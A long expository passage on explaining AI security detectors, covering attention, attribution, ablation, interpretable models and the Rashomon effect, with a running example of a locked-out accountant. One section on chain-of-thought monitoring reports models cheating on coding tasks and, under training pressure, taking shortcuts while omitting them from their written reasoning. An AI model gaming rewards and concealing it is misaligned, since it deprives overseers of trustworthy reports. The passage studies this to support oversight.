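In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that attention weights show which words a model relied on. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. Most of their models used a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word in both directions, so its representation of each word also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer then weighted the words. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

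The ranking of words by attention agreed only weakly with the ranking by gradient. On the seven tasks with two classes, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when a simple network that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network. This suggests that the agreement was weak because a recurrent network mixes information from other words into each position, so the attention weight applies to much more than the word printed there.

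They then changed the weights directly in trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also used a program to find weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights focused on the word "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both.

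Discharge notes showing that the patient had diabetes were an exception. A few words in these notes were enough to show the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction considerably. An alert that depends on one telltale command may be more like those notes than like a film review, though none of the experiments in this dispute used security data.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of what information those inputs contained. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's classification changed. In models that weighted whole sentences, it changed for only about 9% to 14% of the texts, although a typical text had ten sentences or fewer. Removing the highest-weighted sentence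 still had more effect than removing a random one.

Next they removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention weights rank items well by importance, removing the highest-weighted items first should change the decision quickly. But removing items in order of gradient usually changed it sooner. In every model that mixed words with their context, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, much as Jain and Wallace had found.

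Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative weights, which no model had produced. Jain and Wallace had imposed them on a trained model, separately for each text. It is hardly surprising that a search for such weights succeeds, because an average film review has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one score to preserve.

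"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by forcing every weight to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper dropped the two news datasets from later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less significant that a search can find very different weights for those patients.

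Their most persuasive test gave the weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The test compared equal weights, weights the simple network learned itself, weights from the original attention model, and weights from an "adversary", a complete model trained to match the original's predictions while attending to different words.

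| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that hadn't produced them, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights mostly worked much worse, except on the anemia notes.

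However, the adversaries are also evidence for the other side. On film reviews, one of them classified as accurately as the original (F1 of 0.906), and its scores differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Yet its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The objection about imposed weights doesn't apply here, because this was a complete, working model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this result should concern anyone who looks to attention for one true, faithful explanation.

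Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account with no equally good alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a plausible account can be useful even if it isn't faithful. That may be fair for a researcher exploring a dataset, but the accountant needs a faithful account.

### What later work settled

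Researchers still disagree about the general question. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, said that no resolution was expected soon, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested. The 2026 paper also notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers, not models that generate text.

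Raw attention weights leave out the values they multiply, as the example with the swapped weights shows. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists fixes that followed the dispute, including one that accounts for the size of the value vectors. With that fix, a weight of 0.9 on a value of almost zero counts for almost nothing. The paper also cites two other researchers who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist.

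Recent results suggest that those other methods are a less reliable standard for judging attention. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient explanations on seven language models by deleting the words they ranked highest. In 18 of 56 English settings, the explanation did worse than chance. Most of these failures came from gradients, which often gave the top score to an unimportant word at the start of the sentence. Attention's results depended heavily on the model and the task. With 50% as chance, it scored 44.0% for GPT-2 on film reviews and 86.4% for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace's low correlations therefore can't show by themselves that attention was at fault. They acknowledged this in 2019, when they declined to treat gradients as ground truth.

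*ICE* also compared the explanations with the words that people had marked as important. In three of the models, agreement with people had almost no correlation with faithfulness (an absolute value below 0.04). Highlighting the words an analyst would have chosen therefore doesn't make an interface safer.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports nearly the same attention weights when a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and when it used the word anyway. The weight on the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, meaning that it shows where information could flow from, but not what the model did with it.

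### Following the weights through many layers

The early studies used models with only one or two attention layers, but a transformer may have dozens, and each one further mixes information from different positions. In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the weights layer by layer to try to trace them back to the original input.

Suppose the last layer takes half its information from the password reset's position, and in the layer before that, that position took 0.8 of its information from the new-laptop login. Rollout multiplies these shares, which gives the login 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through this route, and then adds the login's shares through all the other routes. Before multiplying, it averages the attention heads in each layer. It also assumes that half of each position's contents carry over from the layer below, because transformers add each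 layer's output to what was already there.

Rollout corrects the mistake of crediting the reset with color that may really belong to the login. It doesn't fix the problem with the value vectors, because it multiplies only the attention weights. It would also produce the same picture whether the detector's verdict was "attack" or "harmless", so it can't show which actions counted against the accountant and which counted in her favor.

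Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the verdict's score, say 0.93, and passes it backward through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer so that their shares add up to 0.93. Sarpong and Commey call this a conservation rule. If a unit received 4 from one earlier unit and 2 from another, the first gets two thirds of that unit's share and the second gets one third. At the input, each action has a share of the 0.93.

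The simple rule goes wrong when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit received 4 and −3, its total is 1 and the shares become 400% and −300%. Developers have proposed several variants, and the choice among them affects the result. Attention adds another choice, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. A common shortcut treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance through the values, so the explanation leaves out why the detector gave the login so much weight. Sarpong and Commey also note that one common variant, applied to a simple type of network, gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so agreement between those two methods is not independent confirmation.

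### Removing a head and measuring the effect

Rollout and relevance propagation describe a calculation that has already happened. Another approach is to change part of the network and see whether the output changes. Kadem and Zheng trace how researchers came to prefer this approach for attention heads.

The simplest version sets one head's output to zero and measures how much accuracy falls, which takes one test per head. Michel and colleagues did this for BERT's 144 heads in 2019 and found that removing any one of them usually made little difference. The same year, Voita and colleagues instead trained a translation model to use as few heads as possible. The last heads to be removed had recognizable roles, such as attending to neighboring words, tracking grammatical relations or picking out rare words.

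Setting a head's output to zero has the same flaw as randomizing features, since the network may fail only because its state is abnormal. Researchers can instead replace the output with its average over the dataset, or with the output from a second run on a slightly different input. In the accountant's case, a researcher could run the detector on the same session with her old laptop, copy one head's output into the run with the new laptop, and record how far the score falls. If copying a single head's output lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.30, that head very probably carries the information about the device. This test also measures the head's effect on one decision rather than on the model's average accuracy.

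Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose two heads both detect new devices and either is enough to trigger the alert. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.93, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair of BERT's heads takes 10,296 runs, and testing larger groups soon becomes unmanageable.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, for a stated set of changes, if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a stated margin and the model's training covered the changed states. Few vendors train a detector on sessions with missing pieces, so most tests of an existing detector wouldn't meet the second condition.

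### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

We can know that one head matters without knowing what information it carries. Reading single units doesn't help much, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the activity accurately while using as few patterns as possible. Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a detector, one pattern might be active mainly for newly issued devices.

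For the accountant's login, the result would be a short list of active patterns, perhaps "new device" and "foreign network", which is easier to read than thousands of raw numbers. But a person wrote the labels after looking at examples, so they may be plausible but wrong. The sum also never reproduces the layer exactly, and the part it misses could have mattered to the decision. An active pattern only shows that the information was present. To show that the detector used it, a researcher has to suppress the pattern and see whether the score drops.

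Circuit tracing connects such patterns into a diagram for one input, with arrows showing which patterns strengthened or weakened others on the way to the output. Of the methods here, it comes closest to a step-by-step account of a single decision. But the diagram describes a substitute model, built from the patterns, that only approximates the original. The version Anthropic researchers published in 2025 also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show what happened to the information about the laptop but not why the model attended to it. At present, these tools require access to the model's internals and researchers who can spend hours on one decision, and an SOC that buys its detector from a vendor usually lacks both.

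### Two kinds of written reason

A language model used for triage can write its reason next to the verdict. For the accountant, it might write that the login came from a hotel network abroad, the laptop is a week old, and there is no travel booking. An analyst can check all three claims. The network and the laptop are in the logs, but a search turns up a booking, so the note is partly false and the analyst should probably unlock the account.

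If the cited facts are true and sufficient, they justify the lock even if the model relied on something else. The main danger is that the note omits relevant facts. It could cite three true facts against the accountant but leave out that she passed a fingerprint check, so the analyst also has to look for evidence that isn't in the note.

Suppose the note instead states that the new laptop weighed most heavily in the model's assessment. This is a claim about the model's own reasoning, and nobody can confirm it from a log. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring the faithfulness of such explanations an open problem.

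The difference between these two kinds of reason matters most across many cases. If the model is actually reacting to new laptops, it may lock out a dozen employees in a month and write a different, factually correct note for each. Checking the notes one at a time would not reveal that new laptops triggered the lockouts.

A counterfactual can still test a self-report. The analyst changes the laptop in the record to an old one and reruns the model several times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the verdict stays the same, the laptop wasn't decisive, regardless of the explanation in the note. Attribution methods can help the analyst choose what to change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents one that traces an answer back to the input through the model's written reasoning. Tests on mathematics problems deleted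 the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became. The method beat simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer. This is more promising than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses the text while working out its answer. But the model can also work some things out without writing them down.

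Most of the evidence concerns monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehavior. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal a shortcut while omitting much of what else influenced the answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a language model was much better at catching another model cheating on programming tasks when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, found that leading models were "generally—but not perfectly" monitorable and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. This suggests that a triage model's reasoning is useful evidence of a problem when it mentions something suspicious, such as basing a verdict on the employee's name, but weaker evidence that the name played no part when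 it doesn't mention it.

Training can make it even less informative when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

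The result should worry anyone who builds triage tools, even though this was one small run and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Suppose analysts give low ratings to notes that cite a new laptop because the reason seems odd, and the vendor trains the model on those ratings. The ratings would improve whether the model stopped relying on laptops or only stopped mentioning them.

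Such penalties are only one cause. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another, training that rewards something other than what the developers intended, and lists other possible causes. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that changes in training data, or simply continued scaling, could weaken monitorability. Larger models might then reveal less even if nobody penalizes their reasoning. OpenAI's tests of its recent Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than that of earlier models.

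Many analysts won't see the reasoning anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what vendors disclosed as of May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries instead of the raw text. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the setting, and the default for several of its newest models was nothing. A summary is another model-written text, and it can omit the one sentence about the laptop even if the original reasoning included it.

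## Which models can be read directly, and how do they work?

A vendor's summary can leave out the laptop because the summary is separate from the calculation that locked the account. In an interpretable model, the calculation is the explanation. Small decision trees make the whole calculation readable, while several newer designs make only part of it readable and use a deep network for the rest.

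### Sparse decision trees and rule lists

The simplified detector from the Shapley example is already a readable model. Written as a decision tree, it has two questions on each path and four end points, called leaves:

| | New device | Known device |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual country | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Usual country | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An analyst answers yes to both questions about the accountant's login and reads 0.90. In a tree learned from data, this number would normally be the share of attacks among the training logins that reached the leaf, such as 180 out of 200. Her two counterfactuals, 0.30 and 0.20, are in the same table, so no separate program has to search for them.

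A program usually grows a tree from the top. It tries every feature and cutoff, keeps the question that best separates attacks from harmless logins, and repeats this within each of the two groups. If nothing stops it, it ends up with a huge tree that has memorized accidents in the training data. Developers keep a sparse tree small on purpose, for instance by searching for the tree with the lowest value of

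error rate + λ × number of leaves

With λ set to 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training logins.

A rule list puts similar conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that matches decides the case:

1. If the user mistyped the password more than five times, raise an alert.
2. Otherwise, if the device is less than ten days old and the country is unusual, raise an alert.
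3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The accountant's login does not match the first rule but matches the second. Each rule applies only to logins that matched none of the earlier rules, so a reader has to keep 29 exceptions in mind to understand rule 30.

Trees also become harder to read as they grow. A tree with five levels has at most 32 leaves, but one with 20 levels can have more than a million. An analyst can still follow one login through 20 questions, but nobody could check the whole tree. Small trees have another problem, which is that their scores can jump at a cutoff. With a cutoff of ten days, a nine-day-old laptop in an unusual country scores 0.90 and an eleven-day-old one scores 0.30, although the two extra days mean very little.

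### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a design from Microsoft Research, has one curve for each feature. To score a login, it looks up the height of each curve at the login's value and adds the heights together, along with a few terms for pairs of features:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here b is a starting value, and the second line converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The curves come from boosting, like the ensembles described earlier, but each small tree uses only one feature. The program cycles through the features many times, then adds each feature's trees into a single curve. There may be thousands of trees, but the reader needs only one plot per feature and a colored grid for each pair.

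With invented curves, the accountant's login could work out like this:

| Term | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.0 |
| Country | Unusual | +1.8 |
| Device age | 7 days | +1.5 |
| Hour | 2 a.m. | +0.9 |
| Mistyped passwords | None | −0.4 |
| Country and device age together | Unusual, 7 days | +1.8 |
| Sum | | 2.6 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.6)), or 0.93. Anyone with the plots can also work out what would have changed the score. If the hour curve is at −0.3 at two in the afternoon, the sum falls to 1.4 and the score to 0.80, which would still have triggered an alert. If the device curve is at −0.6 for her old laptop and the pair term disappears, the sum is −1.3 and the score is 0.21.

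*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes such explanations of single predictions as exact. That is correct, because the table shows the numbers the model added up. But the numbers can still be misleading about which features matter. An unusual country and a long distance from the last login carry almost the same information, so training can split the effect between their two curves nearly arbitrarily. An analyst who sees +0.2 for the country might wrongly conclude that foreign logins hardly matter to the model.

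A curve can also have a bump caused by a handful of odd logins. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that checking for this normally requires bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on many resampled versions of the data. This is slow, so it is hard to know which features matter. They average the trees during boosting instead of summing them, which lets them calculate a curve's uncertainty from theory.

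The number of plots grows with the number of features. The PDF malware dataset from the earlier stability tests has 135 features, which would mean 135 curves and 9,045 possible pairs. An EBM therefore includes only a few pairs, and it has no terms for patterns that depend on three features at once.

### XSEC: comparing an input with learned prototypes

XSEC, the network that did better than LIME and SHAP in the fidelity tests, classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are learned patterns typical of each class. Shreekumar and colleagues gave it ten prototypes per class. With two classes, attack and harmless, it would handle the accountant's login as follows:

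1. Make 20 copies of the login, one for each prototype.
2. Apply a different mask to each copy. A mask keeps some features and sets the others to zero, which here stands for the average value.
3. Pass each masked copy through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers.
4. Measure how close each list is to its prototype.
5. Multiply the 20 similarity scores by weights and add them up for each class.

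The similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance to the prototype and ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.01, a perfect match scores 4.6, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. For most of training, each prototype adds its full similarity score to its own class and subtracts half of it from every other class. XSEC then adjusts these weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other classes toward zero.

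To explain a prediction, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, usually three. It scores each feature by adding up the similarity scores of the prototypes whose masks keep that feature. For example, if the three similarity scores are 4, 3 and 1, the device gets 7 if it is kept by the first two masks, and the country gets 4 if it is kept only by the first.

The masks are the most useful part to inspect because they are the same for every login. An auditor can read all 20 before anyone installs the system. If every mask sets the employee's nationality to zero, that feature cannot affect a verdict, which is a stronger assurance than any post hoc method gives. The auditor has to check that the values are exactly zero, because training only pushes them toward 0 or 1.

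The encoder is much harder to read because it is a deep network. If a mask keeps the device, the country and the hour but the encoder's output depends only on the device, the explanation still gives all three equal weight. The prototype doesn't help, because it is a learned list of numbers rather than a past login that an analyst could open. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that displaying it would not be meaningful. An analyst who reads "Resembles attack prototype 7" can therefore see which features the model compared, but not what about them looked like an attack. This makes XSEC closer to an opaque model with restricted inputs than to a decision tree.

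Its accuracy is also lower than that of the most accurate network that Shreekumar and colleagues tested on each dataset. (Two networks tied on PDF malware, and the table uses the one with fewer false positives.)

| Dataset | Accuracy, XSEC | Accuracy, best network | False-positive rate, XSEC | False-positive rate, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
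| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% | 1.10% | 0.85% |
| Malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% | 1.32% | 0.88% |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 100.0% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

Shreekumar and colleagues call this "minimal performance compromise". The phrase is fair for the last row, but not for PDF malware, where the error rate rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, or from 3 mistakes to 21 on a test set of 2,000 files. On phishing, XSEC wrongly flags about 71 of every 1,000 legitimate pages, compared with 31 for the best network, a difference that a team already overwhelmed by false alarms would notice.

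Part of the gap comes from the choice of ten prototypes per class. With three prototypes, XSEC labels every PDF file as malware and is right half the time. With 20, its accuracy on PDF files rises to 99.70%, and its false-positive rate on phishing pages falls to 5.6%. But the explanations then do slightly worse in the fidelity tests on PDF files and much worse on the two network datasets. The auditor also has twice as many masks to read.

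On three of the five datasets, the best network was also a prototype model, ProtoPNet, designed for images. Comparing inputs with prototypes therefore need not reduce accuracy, and XSEC's masks may be the more likely cause of its lower accuracy. However, ProtoPNet's feature scores came from gradients, so its explanations have the weaknesses of post hoc methods.

XSEC's explanations did expose something odd in the network intrusion data. They ranked "minimum time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, among the top three features in both of the correctly classified examples that Shreekumar and colleagues discuss. Most harmless connections in this dataset have a value of 31, while attacks often have higher values, a pattern that Shreekumar and colleagues say is specific to the dataset. In another example, XSEC flagged a harmless connection with a value of 254, and an analyst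 could have guessed why from the explanation.

### DeepWeave: a network that works with written rules

DeepWeave, an intrusion detector described in *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026), combines an opaque network with short, readable rules. The network gives a probability for each type of attack, the detector checks the same traffic against the rules, and a stated policy determines how to combine the two results.

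A program writes the rules. For each type of attack, it finds the features that differ most from normal traffic and sets cutoffs at percentiles of the normal values. A rule might require a connection rate above the 99.5th percentile, and the team can recalculate that cutoff when the network changes. The program joins up to three conditions into a rule and gives it a role based on its performance on separate data:

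- A sufficient rule has a precision of at least 90% and flags no more than 1.5% of harmless traffic.
- A helper rule catches at least 35% of the attacks of its type and flags no more than 5% of harmless traffic.
- A disqualifier blocks a verdict because the traffic looks like something else.

Under a policy called Anchored, a sufficient rule can raise an alert alone, but a helper rule counts only if the network also predicts an attack. The stricter Guarded policy requires both a rule and the network to indicate an attack for every attack verdict.

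The analyst sees which conditions held and how strongly. In one example, the verdict is a SYN flood, an attack that opens many connections without completing them. The explanation lists a very high rate of connection requests (probability 0.94) and repeated incomplete connections (0.88). The analyst can check both in the traffic records.

The role of the rule determines how much of a verdict the analyst can check. Under the Anchored policy, about three quarters of the alerts rested on a sufficient rule alone. This share fell from 84.5% when the network had trained on five examples of each attack to 46.3% when it had trained on 500, as the network improved and took part in more alerts. For alerts that involve the network, the analyst can read the helper rule and the network's probability but not the reason for that probability.

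The helper rules are also less precise. Under the Guarded policy, with 50 training examples per attack, alerts from sufficient rules were right 90% to almost 100% of the time. Alerts from helper rules were right between 59% of the time, for bot traffic, and 97%, for port scans, even though the neural network had agreed with them. Password guessing had no sufficient rule, and about 53 of its 245 alerts were wrong. About a fifth of the test traffic was attacks. Attacks are far rarer on a real network, so precision would probably be lower there for both kinds of rule.

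Some rules are easy to read but hard to justify. The sufficient rule for bots requires destination port 8080, which many ordinary web services also use, and one property of the connection's settings. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that port numbers may reflect the recorded traffic and not carry over to other networks. They also manually removed the rules that depended on identifiers from particular recordings. In a single fully automated trial, rules that a program derived from the data reached an average F1 score of 0.43 across classes, and rules proposed by two language models reached 0.77 and 0.70. The system's existing rules reached 0.84. A person still seems to be needed to decide which rules make sense.

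Saad and colleagues report that deleting the conditions in a DeepWeave explanation (2.4 on average) cut the verdict's probability to 11% of its original value. For an ordinary network, deleting the top feature named by integrated gradients or SHAP left it at about 90%. The comparison favors DeepWeave because the test used the Guarded policy, which allows no attack verdict without a rule. The design therefore already guaranteed that the rules would matter, which the result confirms.

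DeepWeave helps most when labelled attacks are scarce. With 50 examples per attack, the Guarded version scored 0.924 on single packets, against 0.632 for the network alone, although the program had generated the rules from a larger pool of past data. With 5,000 examples, a random forest reached 0.995 and the best version of DeepWeave 0.985. These results come from public benchmark recordings, and no analysts took part.

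### Tabular foundation models

A login is a row in a table, and some recent transformers, called tabular foundation models, are built for tables. They are pretrained on many datasets, often artificial ones. An organization then gives the model labelled past logins and a new one, and the model predicts the new login's label without further training. These models are accurate but opaque, so researchers have tried replacing the last step with one that people can read.

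*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaces a foundation model's prediction with a linear formula. Its system, TICL³, first fits one formula to the foundation model's predictions for all past cases. For a new login, it uses the foundation model to find the 400 most similar cases, fits a second formula to the first formula's errors on those cases, and adds the two formulas together. If a new device has a coefficient of 0.2 in the first formula and 0.3 in the second, its coefficient for this login is 0.5.

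This resembles LIME, except that TICL³ makes its prediction with the formula. The reader can inspect every coefficient and check that the contributions add up to the score, but cannot see how the transformer selected the 400 cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced which cases the system chose, and therefore all the other coefficients. So the accountant's nationality may have played a part even if its coefficient is zero.

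In 386 evaluations on four general collections of datasets, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model. The evaluations used at most 1,600 rows of training data, so the 400 "similar" cases were always at least a quarter of the data, although closer cases counted for more. A faster version gave every feature a coefficient of zero for 43.8% of the real cases examined, leaving those cases unexplained.

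Another of their tests shows that a faithful formula can still misidentify the features that determine the answer. On artificial data where the researchers knew those features, TICL³ picked them out with an average F1 of 0.54, while LIME, applied to the original foundation model, averaged 0.71. Even so, TICL³'s coefficients are the ones that produced its score, and someone disputing that score needs to know them.

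*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes KernelICL, a system whose last step is a weighted average of past outcomes. If KernelICL rates five past logins as equally similar to the accountant's, and four of them were attacks, the score is 0.8. An analyst can open the five records and check whether the comparison is reasonable. It may not be if, for example, all four attacks involved stolen passwords and many failed attempts, and the accountant's login did not.

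Five cases are easy to check, but KernelICL is most accurate when it uses many more. Miftachov and colleagues measured how widely the weights spread, as an equivalent number of equally weighted cases. Across 55 datasets, the version that weights its nearest neighbors equally reached 82.79% accuracy with about 12% of the training rows, and the version with smoothly declining weights reached 82.87% with about 29%. The original foundation model, run once, reached 83.05%. With 10,000 past logins, 12% would mean about 1,200 records per decision, too many for an analyst to review. Limiting the system to five neighbors reduced accuracy to 81.28%, but losing 1.5 points may well be worthwhile for an explanation that fits on one screen.

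The transformer still determines which cases count as similar. Miftachov and colleagues checked its notion of similarity on a diabetes dataset and found that KernelICL's neighbors were closer in blood sugar and body mass index, the main risk factors, than those from a standard method. A security team could run the same check to see whether its model matches logins mainly by device. The accountant couldn't run this check, and privacy rules might prevent her from seeing her colleagues' logins.

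### Language models with named concepts

Interpretable language models are newer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. A layer near its output represents the text as a combination of named concepts from a library of more than 33,000, plus an unnamed part for what the library doesn't cover. The score of each possible output word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts and the unnamed part.

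If such a model wrote "suspicious" in a triage note about the accountant, a reader could list the concepts that raised that word's score, perhaps including one called "new equipment". The reader could then suppress that concept and see whether the model still chose that word. Unlike the patterns in a sparse autoencoder, these concepts are part of the model's own training, and each prediction passes through the layer that contains them.

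Steerling-8B can also trace an output to words in the input and to similar training data. Tests that delete input words are more trustworthy for this model than they usually are, because it was trained to fill in hidden words, so text with gaps resembles what it saw in training.

The transformer before the concept layer is as opaque as any other. A reader can see that "new equipment" raised the score, but not how the model determined that the concept applied. One program extracted and merged the tags used as concept names from millions of documents, and another labelled the training text, so a concept may cover more or less than its name suggests. The list of concepts also explains less when the unnamed part contributes more.

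The concept layer appears to reduce performance moderately at this size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments that varied computing power about a thousandfold, the reduction stayed small and did not grow, while the share of the prediction that went through concepts increased with scale.

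## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

XSEC, TICL³ and KernelICL were all slightly less accurate than the best opaque models in the same tests. Many researchers expect this. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that accuracy and explainability "generally tend to trend in opposite directions", with rules, trees and linear models at the explainable end and deep networks at the accurate end. They add that simple models can compete on simpler problems. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes more powerful intrusion detection models as harder to understand.

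Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must give up accuracy. The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns a person can understand, such as the age of a device. On such data, Rudin argues, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than a short rule list or logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Rudin also criticizes a chart of the trade-off from the US defense research agency DARPA because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data.

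One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past crimes had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Rudin believes that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, so this result shows that a short model can match a long questionnaire, but not that it can match a deep network. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. Entrants had to build a black box and explain it, but a readable additive model performed just as well and won a prize.

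Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. Similarly, an analyst who sees that a tree flags every new laptop as suspicious could add a column for employer-issued laptops, which might have kept the accountant's account open. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed.

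### The argument from many good models

Rudin attributes the success of simple models to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For many datasets, many different models fit about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a chosen family that satisfies

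error(f) ≤ lowest error in the family + θ

on the training data. If the best detector misjudges 2% of logins and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every detector with an error of up to 3%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

Suppose a family has 100,000 models, of which 500 are simple enough to read. If 1% of the family is good and the simple models are like a random sample of the family, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only one model in the family is good, the chance is 0.5%.

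Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so they prove a version of their result under more realistic conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its error. The first condition can easily fail; for example, a tree with three questions can't closely match a detector whose verdict depends on ten features at once. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

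They suggest an indirect check, running several different algorithms to see whether they perform about equally well. They tried this on 38 public datasets with logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which can separate classes with a curved boundary. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled hundreds of thousands of trees for each dataset. Where the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about five points of each other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same check as a rule of thumb. It takes little extra work, since most teams try several algorithms anyway.

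In these experiments θ was also five points, which is far too loose for security. In the earlier example with 100 attack events among 1,000,000, a program that never raises an alert has an error of 0.01%. It would belong to the Rashomon set and be as easy to read as any model, even though it misses every attack.

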